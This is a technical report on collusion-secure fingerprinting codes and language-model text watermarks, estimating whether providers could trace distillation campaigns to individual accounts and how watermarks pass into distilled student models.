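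Most of the later reductions in code length came from better proofs and better scoring, with the same random codewords. Tardos scored only the positions where the pirated copy had a 1. He also made the chance of missing every colluder far smaller than the chance of accusing an innocent user, which is the opposite of what most distributors want. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues searched numerically for better settings. They could reduce the constant in the code length from 100 to only about 90 if they kept Tardos's link between the two error rates, but to about 45 if they allowed a higher chance of missing the colluders.

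| Proof | Multiplier of c² ln(n/ε) | Coalition sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | four or more |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | two or more |
| Škorić and colleagues | 4π², about 39.5 | large |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79 | two or more |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | π²/2, about 4.93 | in the limit of very large coalitions |

With the multiplier of 23.79, a code for the same million users and ten colluders needs about 49,000 bits. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video watermark at about seven bits per minute, so the codeword would take up 117 hours of footage, much more than a film provides. The multiplier of 4.93 would shorten the codeword to about 10,000 bits, but the multiplier in Laarhoven and de Weger's proof approaches that value slowly as the number of colluders grows, and ten are too few for it to apply.

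Shorter codes may be enough in practice. Blayer and Tassa simulated Tardos's original scheme with 100 users and coalitions of 5 to 20, and found that a multiplier below 8 was usually enough. They tested four strategies for the colluders: writing a 1 wherever they could, writing a 0 wherever they could, tossing a coin, and choosing each symbol at random in proportion to how many of them had it. Writing a 1 wherever they could worked best for the colluders. The proofs cover every strategy that the marking assumption allows, but the simulations cover only these four, so a distributor who relies on the shorter length is assuming that nobody will find a better attack.

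### The lower bounds

The code's length must grow at least in proportion to c², where c is the number of colluders. Boneh and Shaw had proved a lower bound proportional to c. Peikert and colleagues raised the bound to c² for codes with a limited variety of columns, where a column lists every user's bit at one position. Tardos then proved the c² bound for all codes.

Peikert and colleagues consider a group of c + 1 users, any c of whom may have colluded. At each position, the colluders count how many of them have a 1, then randomly write a 1 or a 0. The probability of a 1 rises gradually with the count, from zero when none of them has a 1 to certainty when all of them do. Swapping one colluder for the user who was left out changes the count by at most one, so it hardly changes this probability, and the pirated word looks much the same whichever user was left out. Any of the c + 1 users could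 be the innocent one, so the distributor can't confidently accuse anyone. Each position gives the distributor evidence of order 1/c² about who was left out, so it takes on the order of c² positions to find out.

Later work determined the best possible constant. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) treats fingerprinting as a two-person zero-sum game between the distributor and the coalition, in which each side has a best strategy against the other. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) gives the shortest possible code length for large coalitions as about 2c² ln n. Tardos's original scoring can't reach that length, so researchers have looked for other ways to score users. Even the best possible scoring method would shorten Laarhoven and de Weger's code by a factor of only about two and a half, and doubling the number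 of colluders would still require a code four times as long.

### Codes that tolerate lost positions

Tardos's proof assumes that the mark survives at every undetectable position, meaning every position where the colluders' copies agree. In practice, damage to the copy may make some marks unreadable even at these positions. This is serious because almost all of the evidence against the colluders comes from them.

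If the colluders erase a fraction f of the undetectable positions, the code must be 1/(1 − f)² times as long, according to *The Blob* (Škorić and Michiels, 2020). Losing half of those positions makes the required code four times as long, and losing nine-tenths makes it a hundred times as long. The factor is squared because the colluders' scores shrink in proportion to the surviving positions, while lengthening the code raises those scores relative to the noise only as the square root of its length.

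A large coalition may not need to damage much of the codeword to erase nearly all the evidence. With 100 colluders, Tardos's biases make all of them agree at only about 11 percent of positions, so an attacker would only need to find and damage those positions.

Codes that withstand such attacks are called robust. Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery (2010), in *Robust fingerprinting codes*, built one from Tardos's code. It still identifies a colluder if the coalition erases any fraction δ of the positions, including undetectable ones of its own choosing. Cohen and colleagues give its length as

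L = O(λ (c log c)² log n / (1 − δ)),

where λ is a security parameter that the distributor raises to make failure less likely. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the constants are very large. Apart from those constants, robustness costs a factor of about (log c)² compared with Tardos's code. Nuida (2009) had already found a general way of converting ordinary codes into robust ones, with a length that also grows as c² (log c)².

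Wrong readings are more harmful than missing ones, because the distributor can see which positions were erased and leave them out, while a 0 that has turned into a 1 looks like genuine evidence. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) reports that Tardos's code does not tolerate any constant fraction of errors, and neither did any other fingerprinting code known to its authors. The paper constructs a variant that tolerates errors in one position out of 75, and does not try to maximize that fraction.

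### The guarantee

Laarhoven and de Weger split the guarantee of a collusion-secure code into soundness, which limits the probability of accusing anyone innocent, and completeness, which limits the probability of missing every colluder. The distributor can set the two limits separately. In an example from Blayer and Tassa, a distributor accepts a three-in-four chance of missing the colluders each time they release a copy. If they keep releasing copies, the distributor should catch a colluder by about the fourth copy.

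Tardos's soundness proof holds for coalitions of any size, but completeness holds only for coalitions of at most c members. If the coalition is much larger than c, each colluder's share of the evidence may be too small to reach the threshold. The distributor may then accuse nobody, but innocent users are still protected against false accusation.

The size of a coalition depends on how many copies its members hold. Laarhoven and de Weger point out that someone with several differently marked copies counts as several users. The provider must set the code's length before it knows who will copy the model or how many accounts they will open, so it has to allow for a laboratory's whole pool of accounts.

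## Code length for a coalition of thousands of accounts

Suppose a provider has n = 10⁸ accounts and wants the probability of naming any innocent account to be at most ε = 10⁻³. Then ln(n/ε) is about 25.3, and the large-coalition formula for Tardos's code, (π²/2)c² ln(n/ε), gives a code length of about 125c². Tardos's original formula, 100c²⌈ln(n/ε)⌉, rounds the logarithm up to 26 and gives 2,600c².

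| Colluding accounts | Tardos's original length | Length with the multiplier 23.79 | Large-coalition formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23,400 | 5,400 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 26 million | 6 million | 1.25 million |
| 24,000 | 1.5 trillion | 350 billion | 72 billion |

The last column is too low for three accounts because its proof holds only for large coalitions. The 5,400 positions in the column before it are safe for any coalition of three. A provider that accepts an even chance of missing all three needs only about 2,500, because Laarhoven and de Weger found that a multiplier of 10.89 is enough in that case. They also calculated how fast the multiplier falls towards 4.93 as the coalition grows. At 100 accounts, the code needs 20 to 50 percent more positions than the last column's formula gives, depending on how often the provider accepts missing the colluders. At 24,000 accounts the gap is about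 5 percent, so 72 billion positions is close to what this code needs.

With one million customer accounts instead of 100 million, every length in the last column falls by only 18 percent. Lowering the false accusation rate from one in a thousand to one in a million makes them 27 percent longer. But if the distiller opens another 24,000 accounts, the codeword grows from 72 billion positions to 288 billion.

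Even the shortest possible code, with a multiplier of 2, would need 29 billion positions against a coalition of 24,000 accounts. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reported no practical scheme that reached this limit, but a year later *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* gave explicit scoring methods that provably reach it.

### The text an account receives

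In the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, the average account received about 670 replies. Anthropic did not publish their length, but assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per reply, each account received about 670,000 tokens. If the provider could hide one position of the codeword in every token, which is a generous assumption, each account's codeword could have about 670,000 positions.

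The text is more than a hundred times as long as the code requires against three colluding accounts. Against 100, the codeword is almost twice as long as the text, and against 24,000 it is more than 100,000 times as long. The replies to all the accounts together, 16 billion tokens, would hold less than a quarter of one such codeword. A code with 670,000 positions can resist a coalition of at most 73 accounts.

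The 24,000 accounts were divided among three laboratories, but Alibaba alone used about that many in the April to June campaign that Lawfare described, with about 1,150 exchanges per account. On the same assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange, each account would have produced 1.15 million tokens, while the codeword has 78 billion positions.

A distiller usually wants a certain amount of text. If it splits the work among c accounts, the codeword has to grow in proportion to c², while each account's share of the text shrinks in proportion to 1/c. For a total of T tokens, the codeword no longer fits in one account's share once c³ exceeds T/125. For the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, the limit is about 300 accounts. Anthropic reported that Moonshot used "hundreds", so even this fairly modest campaign was near the limit or beyond it. For Alibaba's summer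 campaign of 151 million exchanges, the limit is about 1,000 accounts, and the campaign had more than 3,500 at its peak.

One position per token is optimistic, too. Peikert and colleagues remarked that robust ways of hiding a bit usually need a lot of source data per bit. For text, the limit depends on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. Where only one continuation makes sense, as often happens in the middle of a line of code, the provider can't hide anything in the choice of token. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for watermarks that leave the model's output probabilities intact, the number of tokens needed to recover a hidden message is proportional to the message's length divided by the entropy per token. Text with one bit of entropy per token can therefore carry about one position per token, while text with a tenth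 of a bit needs ten tokens per position. At a tenth of a bit, a 670,000-token account receives only 67,000 positions, enough for a code that can trace coalitions of at most 23 accounts.

The same theorem gives the length of text needed to identify an account that acts alone. The probability that an innocent account's key would produce the observed text equals the text's probability under the unmarked model. The provider can therefore accuse an account once that probability is below ε/n, which is one in 10¹¹ here. At one bit of entropy per token, this takes about 37 tokens. Li and colleagues assume that the provider has the exact text, so a distilled model is a much harder case. But the comparison shows that picking one account out of 100 million takes few tokens, and that nearly all of the code's billions of positions are needed to protect against collusion.

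### A coalition larger than the plan

Say the provider plans for 73 colluding accounts and uses all 670,000 positions. An innocent account's score then typically lands within about 820 points of zero, and the threshold for an accusation is about 5,800 points. The colluders' average score, 2m/(πc), depends on how many there really are:

| Actual colluders | Average score per colluder | Threshold |
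|---|---|---|
| 73 | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| 146 | 2,900 | 5,800 |
| 24,000 | at most 18 | 5,800 |

If 146 accounts collude against a code designed for 73, the average colluder's score reaches half the threshold. If colluders' scores vary about as much as innocent accounts' scores, the chance that any of the 146 crosses the threshold is around 3 percent. With 24,000 colluders, the provider has practically no chance of catching any of them. The figure of 18 points is too generous, because Tardos's procedure leaves out the most extreme biases. In a code designed for 73 accounts, the lowest remaining bias is high enough that 24,000 colluders would hold both symbols at almost every position and could write whichever they liked there.

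At the original threshold, innocent accounts are as safe as before, but the provider most likely accuses nobody. Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem. If the provider accused everyone with more than 18 points, it would accuse about 49 million innocent customers.

Some fingerprinting codes do more harm when they fail. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg (2009), in *Two-Level Fingerprinting Codes*, warn that once a coalition exceeds the planned size, the result of tracing "can be useless". In the method they analyse, the distributor picks the user whose codeword is closest to the pirated one. Some codeword is always closest, so the distributor still gets a name, which may well be wrong.

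### One codeword for a whole operator

The main remedy is to give the same codeword to all the accounts that seem to belong to one operator, so that they count as a single recipient in the code. If each of Alibaba's two pools of accounts had shared one codeword, a model trained on replies to both would have come from a coalition of two. Tracing a coalition of that size requires only about 2,400 positions, even with the cautious multiplier of 23.79. The provider also has far more text for each codeword, because every reply to any account in the pool carries it.

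Anthapadmanabhan and Barg formalized this idea in a way that still lets the distributor identify individuals when the coalition is small. Each group gets a random string, and each member gets a copy with a small, fixed share of its symbols changed at random positions. The distributor can identify a user who acts alone, and if two users collude, it can still identify a group that contains at least one of them.

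If the symbols are binary and 5 percent of them are changed, a very long code can hold about 405 bits per 1,000 positions, with 119 to identify the group and 286 to identify the member. A code that had to identify an individual in every colluding pair could hold at most 250 bits per 1,000 positions.

Grouping accounts shortens the code only when many colluders are in the same group. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg point out that one member from each group forms an ordinary fingerprinting code, so if 24,000 colluding accounts are in 24,000 different groups, identifying a group requires as long a code as identifying an account. The provider therefore needs to group accounts by operator. The geographic regions that Anthapadmanabhan and Barg suggest would do little against a network whose accounts can appear to be anywhere.

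### What the logs must supply

The provider has to link accounts before it sends the replies, because it can't change the codeword in text it has already sent. A new account comes with an email address, an IP address and a payment card, but the best evidence, such as synchronised traffic and repetitive prompts, appears only after the account has been used for a while. If the provider started each account on its own codeword and switched it to the operator's codeword once the link became clear, the replies sent before the switch would still carry thousands of separate codewords into the training set.

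Linking also has to be nearly complete. If the provider correctly groups 99 percent of 24,000 accounts, 240 remain outside. Counting the group as one member, the coalition has 241 members and needs a code of 7.3 million positions. To reduce the coalition to 73, the provider could leave no more than 72 accounts unlinked, or 0.3 percent.

This calculation is for the worst case, in which the distiller deliberately combines the replies to hide the group's codeword. A distiller who does not know about the grouping and trains on everything would take 99 percent of the text from the group, whose codeword would be much easier to find. The provider might succeed with a shorter code, but it would lose the guarantee.

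Bans also make it harder to use a shared codeword. Anthropic tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts to a particular organisation so that it can act against them together, and a shared codeword requires the same linking. But Anthropic then bans the accounts, and a shared codeword is useful only while they still receive replies. The provider would have to let a suspected distiller continue, or else have grouped the accounts while its suspicions were too weak to justify a ban. After a ban, the replacement accounts are new, so the provider has to start linking again.

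Links between accounts are still of some use if the provider finds them after giving every account its own codeword, because it can add up the scores of the linked accounts. The colluders' combined score is about 2m/π however many of them there are, while the combined score of c innocent accounts varies by about √(cm). The rough reasoning that gave a code length of 125c² for identifying an individual then gives 125c for confirming a group. For 24,000 accounts this is 3 million positions, if the provider chose the biases for a coalition that large. That is still more than four times the text each account received, but far less than the 72 billion positions needed to identify an individual. The provider has to take the list of accounts from its logs, because a search of the scores for groups with high totals would turn up many innocent groups.

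### What a group codeword identifies

If a group of accounts shares a codeword, the provider can determine only that the model was trained on replies to some member of the group. It cannot name the account, because no further analysis of the model could tell the members apart.

When accounts in a group share a codeword, the code limits only the probability of accusing a group in which nobody took part. It does not protect an innocent account that the provider has put in a guilty group. Such mistakes are likely with proxy services, because they mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and sometimes use stolen API keys. A codeword for a whole proxy network would identify only the reseller, which might have sold access to several laboratories.

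If the provider already knows which laboratory is behind a group, finding the group's codeword in a model is evidence that the laboratory trained on the replies, but it doesn't identify a new suspect.

The provider can give each account it has not linked to anyone its own codeword, but then c grows with every account that the distiller keeps separate. Alternatively, it can give all of these accounts one default codeword, which keeps c small, but tracing a model to that codeword would point to millions of ordinary customers.

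Purchased transcripts are the hardest case because the provider may have no way to link the accounts behind them. If a data vendor like those that supplied SenseTime buys from many applications and routing services, the accounts belong to different businesses and need not share a payment card, a server or a pattern of prompts. Only the sale of the transcripts connects them, and it takes place outside the provider's systems.

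## Writing an account's code into generated text

A provider hides an account's codeword, which is a list of bits, in the random draw that picks each token of a reply. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that needs one more adjective. A model would hardly ever pick "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would serve about equally well, and normally a random number settles the choice between them. To watermark its text, a provider instead computes this number from a secret key and the last few words. The word choices still look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recompute the numbers and check whether a text follows them more closely than expected by chance.

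### Keyed sampling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one of the first methods, the Gumbel scheme, while working at OpenAI in 2022. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for every token on the list. It then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. With invented numbers, the weather sentence might look like this:

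| Token | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| grey | 0.399 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| sugary | 0.001 | 0.95 | almost 0 |

"Grey" is chosen here, even though "sugary" has the highest r, because the exponent greatly lowers the scores of improbable tokens. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability p.

The test works because the winning tokens tend to have high values of r. The key holder recomputes r for each token in a suspect text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In text written without the key, the total averages 1 point per token. If every token were an even choice between two words, marked text would average 1.5 points per token. A 200-token passage would then score about 300 if marked, and 200, give or take 14, if not.

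The mark adds much less to the score when text is predictable. If the model gives one token a probability of 99 percent and a single alternative the rest, marked text averages only 1.05 points per token. Over 200 tokens, the mark adds about 10 points, which is less than the chance variation. This test would need about a hundred times as much text to reach the same confidence as in the even case. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where there is no choice of token for the watermark to influence. In code, the mark appears mainly in places such as comments, so a distiller that collects coding sessions, as Xiaomi did, receives less of any fingerprint per token than one that collects essays.

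### Biased lists and distortion-free marks

Another family of watermarks changes the probabilities themselves. The software uses the key and the preceding token to divide the token list into a "green" part and the rest, then adds a fixed bias to the score of every green token before drawing the next one. A bias of 2 multiplies a green token's odds by about 7.4, so an even choice between a green token and a non-green one becomes 88% to 12%. The test for the watermark counts the green tokens in the text.

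This method also works poorly on predictable text. If the only sensible token has a probability of 99.9 percent and is not green, a bias of 2 lowers its probability only to 99.3 percent, and a bias large enough to leave a clear mark would start to introduce errors. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues also describe the difficulty of selecting green tokens in such text without disrupting its natural flow.

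Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free, meaning that the average over all keys leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But the key and the preceding words together determine the next token, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, still chooses tokens partly by chance. In an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper explained the idea with two words, "warm" and "cold", that are equally likely under the model. Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 percent and half lower it to 30 percent. The average is still 50 percent, and both words remain possible under any one key. An "entropy budget" limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up.

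That freedom makes the mark harder to find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse texts in which only a fraction ε of the tokens still carry the mark and the model has a probability Δ of choosing something other than its most likely token. Their results imply that the length of text the best test needs grows roughly as 1/(ε²Δ) for the Gumbel scheme and 1/(ε²Δ²) for the basic form of textGrain. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 99 percent at every step, textGrain needs on the order of a hundred times as much text as the Gumbel scheme. They also construct a toy scheme that preserves just as much randomness and is easier to detect, so the weakness comes from the way textGrain is constructed. For both marks, if editing leaves only a tenth of the marked tokens in place, the test needs about a hundred times as much text.

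### Two keys for every position

One key shared by all customers can show that a text came from the provider's model, but not who received it. Giving every account its own key would identify the recipient, but the provider would have to test each suspicious text with every key, which for ChatGPT means 180 million tests. Cohen and colleagues instead use two keys for each position of a codeword, one for a 0 and one for a 1. All accounts share these keys, so codewords of L positions need only 2L keys in total.

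Each account's codeword determines which key the account gets from each pair. The software generates each reply in blocks, which are stretches of text long and unpredictable enough for an ordinary watermark test to succeed. For each block, it picks a position of the codeword at random and generates the text with the account's key for that position. To read the codeword back, the provider tests the suspect text with all 2L keys. For each position, it records a 1 if it finds the 1-key, a 0 if it finds the 0-key, and a missing value if it finds neither.

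The method also handles collusion. Take the two codewords 0110 and 0011, and suppose their owners mix their replies into one document:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account's key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second account's key | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keys in the mixed document | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

Neither account received text made with the 1-key for position 1, so the provider will almost certainly not find that key in the document. The colluders can affect only positions 2 and 4, where their codewords differ. This limit is called the marking assumption. For films, it depends on where the pirates can find the marks, but here it follows from the secrecy of the keys. Where both keys turn up, the provider records a 0, which is valid because one of the colluders had a 0 there. The provider then runs the recovered word through the tracing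 procedure of a collusion-secure code, such as a robust version of Tardos's code.

### How much text the proof requires

Cohen and colleagues prove that tracing works whenever the suspect text "approximates enough blocks" of what the model wrote. The blocks can come from many different replies, in any order, with other text between them. What counts as an approximation depends on the underlying watermark. They build mainly on the scheme from *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023), which can detect the watermark in any unbroken stretch of output with enough entropy. With that scheme, the proof covers only blocks that survive word for word. An editor can shuffle paragraphs and delete most of them, but changing a word in every block takes the text outside the guarantee. Other schemes tolerate edits within a block, but Cohen and colleagues only conjecture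 that those schemes remain robust when a user sends many prompts.

Earlier proofs covered only a single reply to a single prompt, so their guarantees may fail when a user sends many prompts. Cohen and colleagues describe a watermark that meets those guarantees but switches off whenever the prompt contains marked text. A user could defeat it by pasting one reply into the next prompt. Cohen and colleagues' own proof covers users who choose each prompt after seeing all the earlier replies.

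The number of blocks needed follows from a balls-and-bins model. Each surviving block reveals one position, chosen at random, so the provider sees some positions repeatedly before it has seen them all. It needs about L(ln L + λ) blocks to recover all L positions with a failure probability of e^(−λ). Without collusion, recovering a 28-bit account number with a failure probability of one in a thousand takes 287 blocks.

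Against c colluding accounts out of n, the requirement is of the order of

k = c² log²(c) · log(n) · λ

blocks, where λ is now also the security parameter of the watermark. Surprisingly, a code that can lose half of its positions reduces the number of blocks for large λ, even though the code itself is longer. Finding the last few positions takes most of the text, and a robust code can do without them. For long codes, recovering half of the positions takes only about 0.7 blocks per position.

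These amounts of text are far larger than those estimated by assuming that every token carries one position. A Tardos code for three colluding accounts has about 5,400 positions, and recovering all of them takes about 84,000 blocks. At 400 tokens per block, that is more than 33 million tokens, whereas three average accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February received about 2 million. Even 400 tokens per block may be too few. OpenAI's detector finds textGrain in about 95 percent of 400-token passages on psychology, but at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a provider that tested a text with 10,800 keys would get about 108 false positives, so it needs a stricter test, which requires longer blocks.

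### The theorem on colluding accounts

Cohen and colleagues prove that if up to c accounts collude and the suspect text contains enough blocks, the tracing procedure identifies at least one of them and nobody else, except with negligible probability. This holds against any attack a computer could carry out in a reasonable time. They believe it was the first proof of any resistance to collusion for a language-model watermark.

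The proof requires the watermark to be undetectable. If colluders could tell which blocks came from the same key, they could publish thousands of blocks that all encode a single position, and the provider would recover just one bit. Because they can't sort the blocks this way, whichever blocks they publish encode a random selection of positions.

Most published watermarks, including Aaronson's original scheme, are not undetectable. For these, Cohen and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee, which holds only if the suspect text contains nearly every block that the colluders received. A copier who throws away half of the replies would be outside the proof, though the provider might still trace the copier in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving each position and bit a large set of interchangeable keys, so that colluders rarely see the same one twice. They have no proof that this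 is enough, and it makes the test slower.

With n accounts, checking a text for any watermark takes time proportional to log n, because the number of keys grows with the length of the codeword. Tracing an account that acted alone is just as fast. Tracing accounts that colluded takes time proportional to n log n, because the provider has to compare the recovered word with every account's codeword. If the provider already has a list of suspects from its logs, it can compare the word with only their codewords.

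### Account numbers in a paragraph

Engineers who work on multi-bit watermarks usually set collusion aside and try to fit an account number into a short text. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scheme, in which the software cuts the message into two-bit pieces. The preceding token determines which piece the software encodes next, and the key shuffles the token list and divides it into quarters. The value of the piece (00, 01, 10 or 11) determines which quarter the software favours. The decoder then finds the quarter that turns up most often for each piece. *XMARK* instead favours three quarters and leaves one out, which distorts the text less.

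Researchers report two measures of success. *PURA* (2026) defines bit accuracy as the share of individual bits that the decoder gets right, and match rate as the share of texts from which it recovers the whole message. Match rate is the one that matters for tracing, because an account number with one wrong bit belongs to someone else. In tests by Xu, Hu and colleagues, the two-bit scheme reached a bit accuracy of 95.12 percent for a 16-bit message in 500 tokens. If the errors were independent, the match rate would be about 45 percent. At 100 tokens, the bit accuracy was 83.62 percent, which would give a match rate of about 6 percent under the same assumption.

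Some early schemes had high match rates but were too slow because they tried every possible message. One took about eight hours to extract 32 bits from a short text, according to Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) in *Look It Up*. Their scheme turns a 24-bit number into a 127-bit codeword and writes one bit into each token by favouring one half of the token list. The decoder looks for the closest entry in a secret 256-megabyte codebook and can correct up to 17 wrong bits. A codebook for 32-bit numbers would take up 64 gigabytes.

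Error correction is also important in the scheme by Qu and others, which Janas and colleagues regard as the previous state of the art, and in the scheme from *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which spreads several bits over each token. Park and colleagues compared their scheme with an earlier one called BiMark.

| Scheme | Payload | Length of text | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and others | 20 bits | 200 tokens | 97.6% |
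| Qu and others | 24 bits | about 200 tokens | 96.0% |
| Janas and colleagues | 16 to 24 bits | 200 tokens | nearly 100% |
| Park and colleagues | 32 bits | 200 tokens | 89.8% |
| BiMark | 32 bits | 200 tokens | 20.8% |
| Park and colleagues, 10% of tokens replaced | 16 bits | 200 tokens | 86.0% |
| BiMark, 10% of tokens replaced | 16 bits | 200 tokens | 30.7% |

*HiMark* (2026) reports an "extraction accuracy" of 90.01 percent for 32 bits in 300 tokens, even after paraphrasing. This would be excellent as a match rate, the share of texts from which the whole message is recovered. If it is instead a bit accuracy, the share of individual bits recovered correctly, the whole message would be recovered from only about 3 percent of paraphrased texts.

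So a few paragraphs can carry the 28 bits needed to identify any ChatGPT user, at least in the laboratory. Text from commercial chatbots may be harder to mark. Janas and colleagues got weaker results on very short texts from some models trained to follow instructions, because those models' word choices are more predictable. There is also a limit to how many bits per token any distortion-free watermark can carry reliably, and *ArcMark* (2026) derives a formula for it.

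A provider could use such a scheme to send a longer, collusion-secure codeword in pieces. Each 32-bit payload could hold 24 bits of the codeword and an 8-bit number showing where they belong. The 5,400 positions for three colluders would then fit into 225 passages of 200 tokens, or 45,000 tokens. With longer numbers to label more pieces, an account that received 670,000 tokens could get about 67,000 positions, again enough against 23 colluding accounts. This approach needs far fewer tokens than Cohen and colleagues' construction, but nobody has proved that it resists collusion.

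Error correction may even make colluders harder to trace. Two codewords in Janas and colleagues' codebook typically differ in about 64 of their 127 bits. If colluders blend two replies evenly, the result differs from each codeword by about 32 bits, more than the 17 errors the decoder can safely correct. The closest codeword could then belong to an innocent account. This problem might arise if a distiller splices replies together, but not if each reply is kept whole.

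*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that encodes every bit of a payload of up to 64 bits at every token and gives a confidence score for each recovered bit. A provider could treat the doubtful bits as missing, since a robust fingerprinting code handles missing bits much better than wrong ones.

### The watermarks in use

No large provider has announced a watermark that identifies accounts. The marks now in use are a response to the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The accompanying code of practice has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic, which signed in July, and several other large AI companies.

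Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson describes SynthID-Text as based on the Gumbel scheme. Anthropic states that neither the mark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. A positive test shows only that Claude was probably involved in writing the text. The mark is still well placed to reach distillers because, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it covers supported models worldwide, whether customers use the API, Anthropic's own apps or cloud partners such as AWS. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the sampling settings.

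OpenAI's detector also does not identify the user and reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The watermark's coverage is different, though. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default only in the EU. API customers everywhere have to switch the watermark on themselves, which a distiller has no reason to do.

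*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, and that some Claude users suspected the new watermark of secretly encoding their identity. Whether a watermark identifies anyone depends on the provider's choice of keys. The same software can run with one key for everybody or with keys that depend on the account, and readers would see no difference. Anthropic has ruled out account-dependent keys, but switching to them would be technically easy.

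Even a watermark with account-specific keys would carry guarantees only for copied or edited text. The figure in Rijo's title shows how quickly editing weakens such a mark. According to 樊, OpenAI's detection rate for 400-token passages fell from 92 percent to 66 percent when 10 percent of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17 percent when 25 percent were. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies only if the suspect text still contains enough recognisable blocks of the provider's output. A distilled model answers new prompts in new sentences, which may contain no such blocks, and then the theorem guarantees nothing about whom the provider can trace.

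## Detecting a watermark in a distilled model

A distilled model may inherit a slight preference for the words that the provider's key favoured. A watermark is called radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on marked text. The term comes from 2020 research on images, and *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that it also applies to language models.

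### How a student inherits the mark

Most text watermarks compute their keyed numbers from the last few tokens, called the window. Suppose the window is two tokens long and the teacher gives "overcast" and "grey" equal probabilities after "cold and". With a given key, Aaronson's Gumbel scheme always picks the same one of these words. If it picks "grey", the distiller's training set will repeatedly contain "cold and grey" but never "cold and overcast".

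Fine-tuning then makes the student more likely to produce "grey" after those two words, although its developer knows nothing about the key. Over thousands of windows, the student acquires a faint version of the watermark. This happens even with distortion-free marks, because they are neutral only on average over all keys, and the provider made the student's training text with one key.

A preference the student learns for one window does not carry over to others, because the key favours unrelated tokens after "cold and" and after "wet and". The auditor therefore learns only from windows that occurred in the student's training data, and wide windows recur less often than narrow ones. Sander and colleagues measured the effect on students trained entirely on marked text. They reported p-values, the probability that a model never exposed to the mark would score at least as high by chance. With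 a green-list watermark and 30,000 tokens of student output, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ for two tokens and 0.04 for four. The mark was roughly as easy to detect in the teacher's own text at all three widths, so a provider can't judge from that text alone how well a mark will pass to a student.

### The tests of 2024

In an open-weight audit, Sander and colleagues feed watermarked teacher text into the student and record which token the student would predict at each point. This text contains windows on which the teacher's key acted, so many of the predictions are informative. In a black-box audit, they score only the tokens in the student's answers whose window also occurs in watermarked teacher text.

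If a prompt contains marked text, a model that never trained on marked text may repeat phrases from it, and a naive test counts every repetition as new evidence. Both tests therefore need to score each combination of window and token only once and skip windows that appear in the prompt. Without these safeguards, the black-box test gave models that had never trained on marked text an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have been strong but false evidence against them. With the safeguards, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

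For the main experiment, the researchers had a Llama 2 chat model generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They used a two-token window and fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The results depended on how much the provider knew about the student's training data:

| | Provider has the replies the student trained on | Provider has only similar marked text |
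|---|---|---|
| Open-weight audit | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Black-box audit | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

The black-box audit took about 10,000 queries, which a provider could send to a rival's public chatbot without much difficulty.

A provider with logs falls somewhere between the two columns, because it may have kept its replies without knowing which ones the distiller used. When 5 percent of the student's training data was watermarked, the open-weight audit gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ if one in a thousand of the retained replies had been used for training, and below 10⁻³⁰ if one in ten had. Narrowing the logs to a pool of suspicious accounts can therefore make the test much stronger.

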